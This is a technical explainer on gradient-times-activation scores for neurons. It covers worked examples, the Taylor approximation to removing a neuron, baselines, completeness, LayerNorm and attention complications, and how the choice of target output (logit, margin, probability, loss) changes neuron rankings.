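# Gradient-times-activation scores for single training samples, and the effect of taking the maximum over outputs

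## What is a gradient-times-activation score?

A gradient-times-activation score estimates how much one neuron in a neural network contributes to one of the network's outputs on a single input. It is the neuron's activation (its value on that input) multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. To first order, this product is how much the output would drop if the activation were set to zero.

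Researchers use these scores to decide which neurons they can delete from a network to reduce the computation it needs, and to find the neurons behind a particular prediction. The method is old, but large studies still use it because it takes very little computation. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) computed a version of the score on ten million prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Meta. They then grouped neurons that scored highly on the same prompts. One group consists of six neurons that together favour a word beginning with a vowel after "an".

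### Neurons, logits and gradients

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a simple nonlinear function $f$:

$$h_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij} h_i + b_j\Big)$$

The result $h_j$ is the neuron's activation. A common choice for $f$ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights $w_{ij}$ and biases, which then stay the same, while the activations change from one sample to the next. A sample is one input to the network, along with its label (the correct answer) if it comes from the training set.

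The final layer produces the logits, one raw number per possible answer. An image classifier has one logit per class, and a language model has one per token, a word or piece of a word that could come next. The softmax function turns logits $z_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

During training, a loss function measures how badly these probabilities fit the label. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer.

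Transformers, the architecture of current language models, alternate between attention blocks, which move information between token positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Most work on transformer neurons concerns the MLP blocks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden value inside the MLP block, before the block's last matrix mixes the neurons together, as a neuron's activation. It treats the same neuron at two token positions as two separate units, since the neuron has a different activation at each. Shilov and colleagues simplify this by scoring neurons only at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

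The other factor in the score is the gradient $\partial z_k / \partial h_j$, the rate at which logit $k$ changes as the activation of neuron $j$ changes, with the other activations in that layer held fixed and those in later layers recomputed. Backpropagation computes this derivative, as well as the derivatives with respect to the weights that are used in training.

It works in two steps. A forward pass runs the sample through the network and stores every activation. A backward pass then starts at the chosen logit and moves towards the input, applying the chain rule at each layer:

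$$\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial h_i} = \sum_j w_{ij}\, f'(a_j)\, \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial h_j}$$

Here $j$ runs over the neurons of the following layer and $a_j$ is the weighted sum that enters neuron $j$. Each layer reuses the derivatives from the layer after it, so a single backward pass gives the gradient of that logit for every neuron in the network. Multiplying each gradient by the stored activation adds almost no computation. Removing neurons one at a time would take a forward pass per neuron, and Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of 32 layers.

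### The definition and the table of scores

For neuron $j$, output $k$ and sample $x$, the score is

$$s_{jk}(x) = h_j(x)\, \frac{\partial z_k(x)}{\partial h_j}$$

The neuron's activity raises the logit on this sample if the score is positive and lowers it if the score is negative.

As an example, a small network has three neurons in its last hidden layer (the last layer before the outputs), three outputs (A, B and C) and no biases. On one sample, the neurons' activations are 2, 1 and 4. The weights from the three neurons are (3, 1, 0.5) for A, (1, 4, 0.5) for B and (−4, 0, 0.5) for C. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient with respect to an activation is the weight that connects them.

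| | Activation | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × (−4) = −8 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 4 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 |
| Logit | | 9 | 8 | −6 |

Each column adds up to its logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities of about 73% for A, 27% for B and two in ten million for C, so the network predicts A. Neuron 1 supports A and counts strongly against C. Neuron 2 mainly supports B. Neuron 3 adds 2 to every logit. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, point out that a neuron with equal weights to all classes has no effect on the probabilities, because its contribution cancels between the top and bottom of the softmax fraction.

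So one sample gives a table of scores, with one score for each neuron and output. The score of neuron 1 is 6, 2 or −8, depending on the output. In most published work, each neuron nonetheless gets a single number per sample, which depends on how one chooses to get that number from the neuron's scores in the table.

Part of the reason is size. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) studied an image classifier with 1,000 classes on 50,000 images. Scoring every logit separately would have produced a three-dimensional array for each layer (images by neurons by logits), which they judged intractable to analyse, so they kept only the scores for the largest logit on each image. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the full table of neurons by logits for one position of one prompt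 would have close to 59 billion entries, and each backward pass would compute the scores for only one logit.

The other reason is that gradient methods need a single number to differentiate, here called the target. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) describes the standard methods as attributions of one scalar, such as a class logit or a token's log-likelihood. In classification, the target is usually the output for the correct class, according to Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues in *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Shilov and colleagues use the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token.

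Any smooth target $T$ that depends on the logits amounts to a weighted mix of the table's columns, by the chain rule:

$$h_j \frac{\partial T}{\partial h_j} = \sum_k \frac{\partial T}{\partial z_k}\, s_{jk}$$

One option in Melander and colleagues' code is to use the sum of the two largest logits as the target. The columns for A and B then get weight 1 and the column for C gets weight 0, so the three neurons score 8, 5 and 4. Taking the largest entry in each neuron's row is a different kind of reduction because it can pick a different output for each neuron.

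These decisions change the ranking even in the toy network. Neuron 1 comes first in the column for A, with a score of 6, but neuron 2 comes first in the column for B, with a score of 4. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its causes, argues that an attribution is meaningful only relative to the assumptions that define it, and asks authors to report those assumptions. For a neuron score, the target is the first assumption to report.

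### Why multiply the two factors?

Activation alone is the simplest measure of a neuron's role. In the example, it would rank neuron 3 first for every output, with an activation of 4, although neuron 3 has no influence on which answer scores highest. Activation also has no useful sign. It is never negative after a ReLU, yet Melander and colleagues stress that a highly active neuron may be lowering an output. Neuron 1 does this to output C. They use a distinction from neuroscience to explain that activation reflects a neuron's receptive field (the inputs that excite it) but not its projective field (its effect on what comes after).

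The gradient alone doesn't account for how active a neuron is. For output A, the gradients for neurons 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 1 and 0.5, so neuron 2 ranks above neuron 3. Their scores are 1 and 2, which reverses that order. The two measures differ most when a neuron is inactive. If neuron 1 had an activation of zero on another sample, the gradient of A with respect to it would still be 3, but its score would be zero because it would add nothing to A. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a further change in the neuron's activation, while the score measures how much the neuron currently contributes, relative to a baseline of zero.

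Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of a widely used software library for interpreting networks, explains the intuition using a linear model, where the gradient is a feature's coefficient and the coefficient times the feature's value is its total contribution to the output. The example network is linear from its last hidden layer onwards, so this interpretation is exact for that layer. In an earlier layer, the gradient also depends on the sample, because the factors $f'(a_j)$ in the chain rule switch on and off with the activity of later neurons. The product is then a local approximation.

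### Origins and names

The idea goes back at least to the late 1980s, when Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, wanted to trim unneeded units from small networks. They needed to know how much the network's error would rise without a given unit, but measuring this directly took a pass through the training set for each unit. So they imagined a gate $\alpha_i$ that multiplies the unit's activation, with value 1 for a normal unit and 0 for a missing one, and estimated the rise in error as $-\partial E/\partial \alpha_i$ at $\alpha_i = 1$. By the chain rule, this estimate equals minus the activation times the gradient of the error with respect to the activation.

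One test used a network with four inputs, of which only the first mattered. The learned weights on the inputs averaged 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, which suggests some role for the second and third, but the estimated relevances were 0.46, −0.03, 0.01 and −0.02.

The product reappeared in several places in 2016. Shrikumar and colleagues applied it to the input, multiplying each pixel by its gradient, and found that this improved considerably on saliency maps, which show the gradient alone. They described it as a first-order Taylor approximation of the change in output if the input were set to zero. They mostly used it for comparison with their own method, DeepLIFT, which measures contributions relative to a chosen reference activation.

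In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) also studied what to delete from a network. They removed feature maps, which are grids of activations produced by applying one filter at every position of an image. They ranked the maps by the absolute value of activation times the gradient of the loss, averaged over training examples. This score also comes from a Taylor expansion.

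*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) builds heatmaps from the same two factors, gradients and activations. It takes the gradient of one class's logit, averages it over all positions in each feature map, and multiplies the map by that average. It then sums over the maps and keeps only the positive part. The resulting heatmap shows where in the image the evidence for the class lies, rather than giving a score for each neuron. The product also differs slightly from gradient times activation, because Grad-CAM averages the gradient before multiplying.

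Language-model research uses the same idea under the name attribution patching. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda takes two prompts that differ in one detail and estimates the effect of replacing an activation from the "corrupted" prompt with the one from the "clean" prompt. The estimate is the difference between the two activations times the gradient on the corrupted prompt. If the clean activation is set to zero, the formula gives the plain score with its sign reversed. For attention heads in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates that the method takes about 30,000 times less computation than real replacements. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes the method as input × gradient, rediscovered and renamed. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, and the same paper notes that attribution patching is the version with only one step. Arora and colleagues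 use a newer variant called RelP, which keeps the activation but takes the gradient through a copy of the network whose nonlinear parts are frozen into linear ones.

"Input × gradient" usually refers to the input layer and "gradient × activation" to a hidden one. "ActGrad" has at least two meanings. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, use it for a score with absolute values, which they trace to the pruning literature. Their target is the activity of a feature inside the network, not a class logit. Melander and colleagues use it for the signed product and credit Grad-CAM. The only way to tell whether a paper's "ActGrad scores" keep their signs is therefore to check its formula.

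Captum implements the method as a class called LayerGradientXActivation. It returns an array of the same shape as the layer's output, with one value per neuron for each sample. An option turns off the multiplication, leaving only the gradient. The "target" argument takes the index of the output to differentiate, so each call returns one column of the table. The user has to choose an output unless the network has only one.

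## When does the score equal the effect of removing a neuron?

In the example network, setting neuron 1 to zero lowers logit A from 9 to 3 and logit B from 8 to 6, so the network now predicts B instead of A. The drops of 6 and 2 equal the neuron's scores for A and B because this part of the network is linear. Where a network is not linear, the score only estimates the effect of removing the neuron.

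### The Taylor estimate and its error

Let $T(u)$ be the value of the target when neuron $j$ has activation $u$, with the rest of its layer unchanged and all later layers recomputed. The removal effect is $T(h_j) - T(0)$. Taylor's theorem, applied at the actual activation $h_j$, gives

$$T(0) = T(h_j) - h_j\,T'(h_j) + \frac{h_j^2}{2}\,T''(\xi)$$

for some $\xi$ between 0 and $h_j$. Rearranging,

$$\underbrace{T(h_j) - T(0)}_{\text{removal effect}} = \underbrace{h_j\,T'(h_j)}_{\text{score}} - \underbrace{\frac{h_j^2}{2}\,T''(\xi)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

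The remainder grows with the square of the activation and with the curvature of the target. Molchanov and colleagues wrote out this remainder for the training loss but dropped it, mainly because second derivatives take a lot of computation and partly because they expected ReLU to keep the remainder small.

Optimal Brain Damage, an older pruning method, drops the first-order term because the gradient of the loss tends to zero as training converges, and keeps the second-order term instead. Molchanov and colleagues argued that the first-order term averages to about zero but still varies from sample to sample, so its absolute value remains informative. In their implementation, Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long to rank the feature maps as their first-order method.

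The remainder formula needs a smooth target. A ReLU network is piecewise linear: its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the kinks, where some neuron switches on or off. A formula from Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, covers both cases. They state it for input features, but it applies equally to neurons:

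$$T(h_j) - T(0) = h_j \int_0^1 T'(\alpha h_j)\, d\alpha$$

The removal effect is therefore the activation times the average gradient between zero and the current activation, whereas the score uses only the gradient at the current activation. The two are equal if the target is linear in $h_j$ over that range. Otherwise, they are equal only if the gradient's deviations from its value at the current activation happen to cancel over the range.

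Whether the target is linear depends partly on which target one picks. Here is what happens in the example network when neuron 1 is set to zero:

| Target | With neuron 1 | Without neuron 1 | Removal effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit A | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Margin of A over B | 1 | −3 | 4 | 4 |
| Probability of A | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Log-probability of A | −0.31 | −3.07 | 2.75 | 1.08 |

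The score is exact for the logit and the margin. For the probability it is 0.79, which is too large because a drop of that size would make A's probability negative. For the log-probability it is less than half the true effect. The log-probability is a concave function of the logits, so in this layer its second derivative is never positive and the score can never exceed the removal effect.

Researchers use both of these curved targets. Shilov and colleagues differentiate a log-probability, and Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, differentiate the probability of an answer. They justify the score with the same Taylor expansion.

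### How a bias breaks the estimate

A single bias is enough to make the score wrong, even without any smooth curvature. Take one neuron with activation $h = 5$ that feeds an output $f = \text{ReLU}(h - 3)$. The output is 2 and the gradient is 1, so the score is 5. But removing the neuron lowers the output by only 2, because the output reaches zero at $h = 3$ and stays there as $h$ falls to 0. The average gradient from $h = 0$ to $h = 5$ is 0.4, and multiplying it by the activation gives the correct effect, 5 × 0.4 = 2.

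Every ReLU between a neuron and the target can introduce a kink of this kind. Removing a neuron can also activate later neurons that were inactive before. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, designed a pruning algorithm to show an extreme case of this. It repeatedly removes the active neurons with the lowest absolute scores, then recomputes the scores. They ran it on VGG-16, an image classifier, until a tenth of the neurons remained. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been inactive in the intact network. Their original scores were all zero, so no one could have predicted from them what role these neurons would play once others were removed.

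### What the zero baseline assumes

So far, removing a neuron has meant setting its activation to zero, which assumes that zero is the value the neuron would have if it contributed nothing. Khakzar and colleagues defend this assumption for ReLU networks, where a positive activation means a feature is present and zero means it is missing.

The assumption is less justified for neurons that can take negative values or are rarely near zero. Suppose a neuron usually has an activation of 4 but drops to 0 on a few unusual samples. Its score on those samples is zero, even if the drop changes the prediction. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) similarly warns that a zero baseline tends to assign low scores to input features close to zero, which can be misleading.

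Any other baseline $h_j'$ can take the place of zero:

$$T(h_j) - T(h_j') \approx (h_j - h_j')\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial h_j}$$

If the average activation of neuron 1 were 1.5, its score for A relative to that average would be 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, rather than 6. The score of 6 is exactly the effect of setting the neuron's activation to zero, and the score of 1.5 is exactly the effect of setting it to its average.

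Attribution patching takes the baseline from a second input $x'$. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect they want to estimate as the change in the target on $x$ when the activation from $x'$ replaces the original one:

$$T\big(x;\, h_j \leftarrow h_j(x')\big) - T(x) \approx \big(h_j(x') - h_j(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial T(x)}{\partial h_j}$$

The subtraction is reversed because the formula gives the change caused by the replacement, not the amount lost. Kramár and colleagues allow only replacement values that the network produces on some reference prompt. They note that this excludes values the network never produces, which can result from setting an activation to zero or to its mean.

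A nearby baseline also makes the estimate more accurate. The remainder now depends on the square of the difference between the two activations, so halving the difference cuts the remainder to a quarter if the curvature is constant. This is one reason to compare prompts that differ in a single name or fact. In the bias example, moving the activation from 5 to 4 changes the output by −1, and the formula also gives −1. Moving it from 5 to 2 crosses the kink, so the formula gives −3 when the true change is −2.

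The estimate also depends on the direction of patching. Starting at 2 and patching in 5 raises the output by 2, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Nanda patches clean activations into the corrupted prompt, while Kramár and colleagues mostly do the reverse, so their estimates can differ for the same pair of prompts. The two replacements are also different experiments. Nanda describes patching in a clean activation as testing whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and patching in a corrupted one as testing whether the clean activation was necessary.

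### Completeness in ReLU networks

In the example network, each column of scores adds up to its logit, a property called completeness. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, defines completeness as the attributions adding up to the difference between the output on the actual input and the output at a baseline.

Completeness is obvious for a weighted sum. But it also holds for a ReLU network of any depth, as long as the network has no biases. Doubling all the activations in one layer of such a network doubles every weighted sum in the next layer, ReLU passes the doubling on, and in the end the logits double as well. For any $\alpha > 0$,

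$$f(\alpha h) = \alpha f(h)$$

A function with this property is homogeneous of degree 1. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ and then setting $\alpha = 1$ gives

$$\sum_j h_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j} = f(h)$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the scores. The equation is a case of Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, by which the sum equals $k f(h)$ when $f$ has degree $k$, meaning that $f(\alpha h) = \alpha^k f(h)$. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves the result for the input layer of a bias-free ReLU network. It also holds for each hidden layer, because the part of the network after that layer is itself a bias-free ReLU network. Each layer's scores add up to the full logit, so adding scores across layers would count the logit once per layer.

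Hesse and colleagues list components that preserve this property, including leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative values instead of removing them), average pooling and max pooling. They also show that for a homogeneous function of degree 1, the score equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline, because the gradient doesn't change when all the activations are scaled down towards zero by the same factor.

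Even when completeness holds, a neuron's score can differ from the effect of removing it. If a second neuron replaces the bias of −3 in the earlier example, the output is $f = \text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$, with activations 5 and 3. The scores are 5 and −3, which add up to the output of 2, but removing the neuron with activation 5 still lowers the output by only 2. Euler's theorem describes what happens when all the activations shrink in proportion, which never crosses a kink in a bias-free ReLU network. Removing one neuron changes the proportions, and here it crosses the kink when $h_1$ falls below 3.

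### Biases, smooth activations and normalization

Scaling the activations of a layer does not scale the biases in later layers, so a network with biases is no longer homogeneous. Srinivas and Fleuret restore the balance by giving the biases scores of their own:

$$\sum_j h_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j} + \sum_m b_m\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_m} = f$$

For $\text{ReLU}(h - 3)$ at $h = 5$, the output is 5 − 3 = 2. The neuron's score of 5 is the sum of this output and the 3 needed to offset the bias.

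In practice, biases make a large difference to how closely gradient-times-input scores match integrated gradients. Hesse and colleagues compared the two on three image classifiers, each trained with and without biases. With biases, the average relative difference was 79% for AlexNet, 98% for VGG-16 and 94% for ResNet-50. Without them, it was at most 1.2%, which came from approximating the integral numerically. Removing the biases reduced top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the five highest-ranked) by at most 1.4 percentage points. This makes it a realistic option when training a new classifier, but it doesn't help with a network that already has biases.

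Smooth activation functions add implicit biases to a network. Srinivas and Fleuret approximate such a function by its tangent line at the current input, and the line's intercept acts as a bias. The intercept is zero for ReLU but usually nonzero for a smooth function. For example, SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid. At an input of 1, its output is 0.73 and its slope is 0.93, so gradient times input overstates the output by 27%. Batch normalization, which rescales activations using averages collected in training, also adds implicit biases. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these are often much larger than a network's ordinary biases.

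LayerNorm, the normalization step in many transformers, has a more drastic effect. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm is therefore almost homogeneous of degree 0, and by Euler's theorem the scores of its inputs should add up to almost nothing. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derive the exact relation:

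$$\sum_i s_i^{\text{before}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]} \sum_i s_i^{\text{after}}$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, the sum before LayerNorm is a hundred-thousandth of the sum after it.

This matters most for the residual stream, the running total to which every attention and MLP block adds its output. Nanda had expected attribution patching to work almost perfectly on the residual stream near the end of the model, because little computation remains there, but found that LayerNorm completely breaks it. The gradient is zero along the stream's own direction, so attribution patching misses any change in that direction. Nanda suggests that the problem is smaller for a single neuron, because its output is usually a small vector nearly perpendicular to the rest of the stream, and LayerNorm is close to linear for small changes in such directions.

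### Attention, gates and frozen gradients

An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from different token positions. The weights also depend on the tokens, through a match score for each pair of positions. A token therefore affects the output both through its content and through how much attention each position receives. Ali and colleagues show that, for centred inputs, the gradient-times-activation scores before an attention head add up to the sum of the scores after it plus an extra term. This term depends on the covariance between the match scores and the token vectors, and it need not be zero.

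The sums were tested on two trained transformers. In the one that classifies images of handwritten digits, the total of the input scores was almost anticorrelated with the output the scores were meant to explain.

Ali and colleagues' remedy is to treat the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominator as constants when computing gradients. The forward pass stays the same, but both components become linear in the backward pass. The summed scores then track the output closely, although ordinary biases still cause small gaps. The new scores also ranked input words better. In a test on movie reviews, they started from a blank sentence, restored the highest-scoring words first and measured how quickly the model became confident in the correct class. The area under that curve rose from 0.847 to 0.908. Treating only the LayerNorm denominator as a constant gave 0.907.

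*MambaLRP* (2024) extends the approach to Mamba, a language-model architecture without standard attention. It identifies three places where the scores no longer add up to the output, including SiLU and a multiplicative gate. In the earlier SiLU example, holding the sigmoid factor fixed gives a score of 0.73, which equals the output.

Most current language models have gates in their MLP blocks that multiply two values. A product $h_1 h_2$ has degree 2, so its scores add up to twice its value. With activations 2 and 3, the product is 6 and each score is 6, so the scores add up to 12. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) handles these gates by halving the gradients that pass through the product, as part of the RelP variant of attribution patching. *RelP* (2025) adapts the idea from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that redistribute an output backwards through the layers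 while keeping the total constant.

These repairs can make the scores' total more accurate while making individual scores worse estimates of the effect of removal. Removing either factor of the product reduces the output by all 6 units, which the original scores match exactly. After halving, the scores are 3 and 3, which add up correctly, but neither equals the effect of removal. Similarly, freezing attention gives a score of zero to a neuron that works only by changing which tokens receive attention, although removing it could change the output a great deal. Nanda considers freezing the LayerNorm denominator principled if the model doesn't use LayerNorm for computation, and a mistake if it does.

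### Three readings of one number

People interpret the score as the output's local sensitivity to a neuron, the neuron's share of the output, or the effect of removing the neuron. In a linear model, the share equals the effect of removal, but sensitivity already differs from both. For output A, neuron 2 has a larger gradient than neuron 3 but a smaller score.

Without linearity, those two readings can come apart as well, as these cases show:

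| Target | Activations | Value | Scores | Sum of scores | Removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3h_1 + h_2$ | 2, 1 | 7 | 6, 1 | 7 | 6, 1 |
| $h_1 h_2$ | 2, 3 | 6 | 6, 6 | 12 | 6, 6 |
| $\text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$ | 5, 3 | 2 | 5, −3 | 2 | 2, −3 |
| $\text{ReLU}(h - 3)$ | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

It is safest to read the score as a measure of local sensitivity, because that reading holds wherever the gradient exists. Raising a neuron's activation by 1% changes the target by about 1% of the score. In the last row, a 1% increase adds 0.05 to the output, which is 1% of the score of 5.

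The scores can be read as shares of the target only if they add up to it, which homogeneity of degree 1 guarantees. For each score to equal the effect of removing its neuron, the target must be linear in that neuron between its current activation and zero, with the other neurons held fixed. The product meets only the condition for removal, and $\text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$ meets only the condition for shares. Only a weighted sum of the neurons meets both conditions for all activations.

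Even a correct total can be divided among the parts in more than one way. Sarpong and Commey point out that removing one part measures only what it contributes when all the others are present. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages a part's contribution over all the combinations of other parts it could join. In the product, each neuron adds 6 when the other is present and nothing when the other is absent, so each gets 3.

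Removing several neurons at once is a stricter test. Ancona and colleagues prove that the score, integrated gradients and single-feature removal add up to the effect of removing a group, for every possible group, only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all three give the same answer. A single number per neuron cannot represent interactions between neurons. Similarly, Srinivas and Fleuret prove that for piecewise-linear functions, no set of scores can both depend only on the local linear piece and always account for the full output. A linear function of $D$ inputs has $D$ slopes and a bias, so $D$ scores are one number too few to describe it.

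In a simple classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations plus a bias. For neurons in that layer, the score exactly equals the effect of removing the neuron, and the scores add up to the logit minus the bias. Transformers usually normalize the residual stream again before computing the logits, so even in the last MLP block the score only approximates the effect of removal.

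## Which output should the gradient be taken of?

A neuron's score can change completely depending on which quantity is differentiated. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, call this the "quantity of interest" and say that it identifies the question an explanation addresses. For example, one would differentiate a network's output for "cat" to explain why it classified an image as a cat, and the output for "cat" minus the output for "dog" to explain how it tells cats from dogs.

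Six targets are common. To compare them, suppose the sample in the example network is a training sample with the label B, which the network misclassifies as A. In the table, $t$ is the predicted class, $r$ its closest rival and $y$ the label, so $r$ and $y$ are both B here. $\delta_{kt}$ is 1 if $k = t$ and 0 otherwise. The derivative in the second column is the weight that each logit's scores get in the final score.

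| Target | Derivative with respect to logit $k$ | Scores of neurons 1, 2, 3 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label logit $z_y$ | $\delta_{ky}$ | 2, 4, 2 | What supports the correct answer? |
| Top logit $z_t$ | $\delta_{kt}$ | 6, 1, 2 | What supports the predicted answer? |
| Margin $z_t - z_r$ | $\delta_{kt} - \delta_{kr}$ | 4, −3, 0 | What favours the prediction over its closest rival? |
| Log-probability $\log p_t$ | $\delta_{kt} - p_k$ | 1.08, −0.81, 0 | What makes the prediction more likely, in relative terms? |
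| Probability $p_t$ | $p_t(\delta_{kt} - p_k)$ | 0.79, −0.59, 0 | What makes the prediction more likely, in absolute terms? |
| Loss $-\log p_y$ | $p_k - \delta_{ky}$ | 2.92, −2.19, 0 | What makes the error on this sample larger? |

The sign has the opposite meaning for the loss, where a positive score means that the neuron makes the network's answer worse.

### The label or the prediction?

The label logit and the top logit are the same on every sample that the network classifies correctly. A classifier that has fitted its training data gets nearly all of its training samples right, so the choice between the two logits rarely matters for those samples. The samples it gets wrong are mostly hard or mislabelled, and these are often the ones worth examining.

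On the misclassified sample, neuron 1 has the highest score for the top logit, which explains where the wrong answer came from, and neuron 2 has the highest score for the label logit, which shows what evidence the network had for the right answer. To find out why the wrong answer won, it is better to subtract the top logit (A) from the label logit (B). The scores for B minus A are −4, 3 and 0, so neuron 1 is responsible for the error, and removing it does switch the network's answer to B. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) recommends comparing the correct and predicted classes in this way for misclassified samples.

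In a language model, the label is the token that comes next in the text. The model's top token is often different, so the label's logit and the top logit are different targets much more often than in a well-fitted classifier. A practical advantage of the top logit is that it needs no label. Using it already takes a maximum over outputs, but the chosen output is the same for every neuron.

### One logit or a comparison?

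Neuron 2 scores 1 for the top logit and −3 for the margin, so it supports A by the first target and opposes A by the second. Both scores are exact. Removing neuron 2 lowers logit A from 9 to 8 but lowers logit B from 8 to 4, so the probability of A rises from 73% to 98%. To explain why the network chose A, we should therefore count neuron 2 as evidence against A.

Wang and Wang argue in *Why Not Other Classes?* that explaining an image classifier's output for one class by itself doesn't show what sets that class apart, because features that are important for one class may be just as important for others. Leino and colleagues give an example from VGG-16. They used the gradient, without multiplying by the activation, to find the most influential units in a middle layer for a photo of a sports car. For the "sports car" output, the top two units responded to the wheel and the side of the car,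 which most cars have. For "sports car" minus "convertible", the top unit responded to the hard roof.

Eriksson and colleagues tested the idea quantitatively when they reproduced Wang and Wang's experiments. One of their methods makes heatmaps from gradient-times-activation scores. They applied it to a VGG-16 trained to recognise bird species, on images where the second most likely class had a probability above 10%. They kept the image regions with positive scores for a class, blurred the rest, and measured that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability.

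| Class whose positive regions they kept | Share on the intact image | Share with logit scores | Share with probability scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely class | 0.712 | 0.695 | 0.789 |
| Second most likely class | 0.288 | 0.560 | 0.738 |

Keeping the regions that supported the top class's logit made that class slightly less likely relative to the second class. Scores computed from the probability did better for both classes. Eriksson and colleagues point out that this is unsurprising, since the test measures probability. They also found that the advantage depends on the second class being reasonably likely. On images where the second class had a probability below 10%, the top class's average probability in a similar test of Grad-CAM was 0.981 using the logit and 0.979 using the probability.

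Another experiment, on nine ImageNet classifiers, tested the effect of changing the pixels slightly in the direction of a gradient. Using the gradient of one class's logit mainly raised that logit, while using the gradient of the class's margin over its closest rival raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy.

The margin ignores every class but two, which matters when several answers are plausible. The log-odds of the prediction compare it with all the others at once:

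$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = z_t - \log\sum_{k\neq t} e^{z_k}$$

The derivative of the log-odds has weight 1 on the predicted class and weight $-p_k/(1-p_t)$ on every other class, so the more probable of the other classes count for more. Wang and Wang propose the same weighting. In the example network, B has almost all of the probability outside the predicted class, so the log-odds scores are 4, −3 and 0, the same as for the margin.

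### Why loss scores shrink on fitted samples

The derivative of the loss follows from writing out the softmax:

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_m e^{z_m}$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = -\delta_{ky} + \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}} = p_k - \delta_{ky}$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities minus the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For the example sample with label B, it is about (0.73, −0.73, 0). Neuron 1 scores 6 for A and 2 for B, so its loss score is 0.73 × 6 − 0.73 × 2 = 2.92. Lerma and Lucas (2023) derive the same expression for hidden activations in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*. *ACE* (2025) uses the log-probability version to score neurons in language models.

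As the network fits a sample, $p_y$ approaches 1 and the other probabilities approach 0, so every entry of this vector shrinks quickly towards zero, and the loss scores shrink with it. If only one other class has a non-negligible probability and the margin is $m$, then $1 - p_y$ is about $e^{-m}$ for large $m$. The derivatives of the logit and the margin contain no such factor.

To see the effect, suppose the label is A after all, and further training multiplies the output weights by five. The logits become 45, 40 and −30, and the probability of A rises from 73% to 99.3%. Here is neuron 1 before and after the change:

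| Target | Score before | Removal effect before | Score after | Removal effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top logit | 6 | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| Log-odds of A | 4.00 | 4.02 | 20 | 20 |
| Log-probability of A | 1.08 | 2.75 | 0.13 | 14.99 |
| Probability of A | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.99 |

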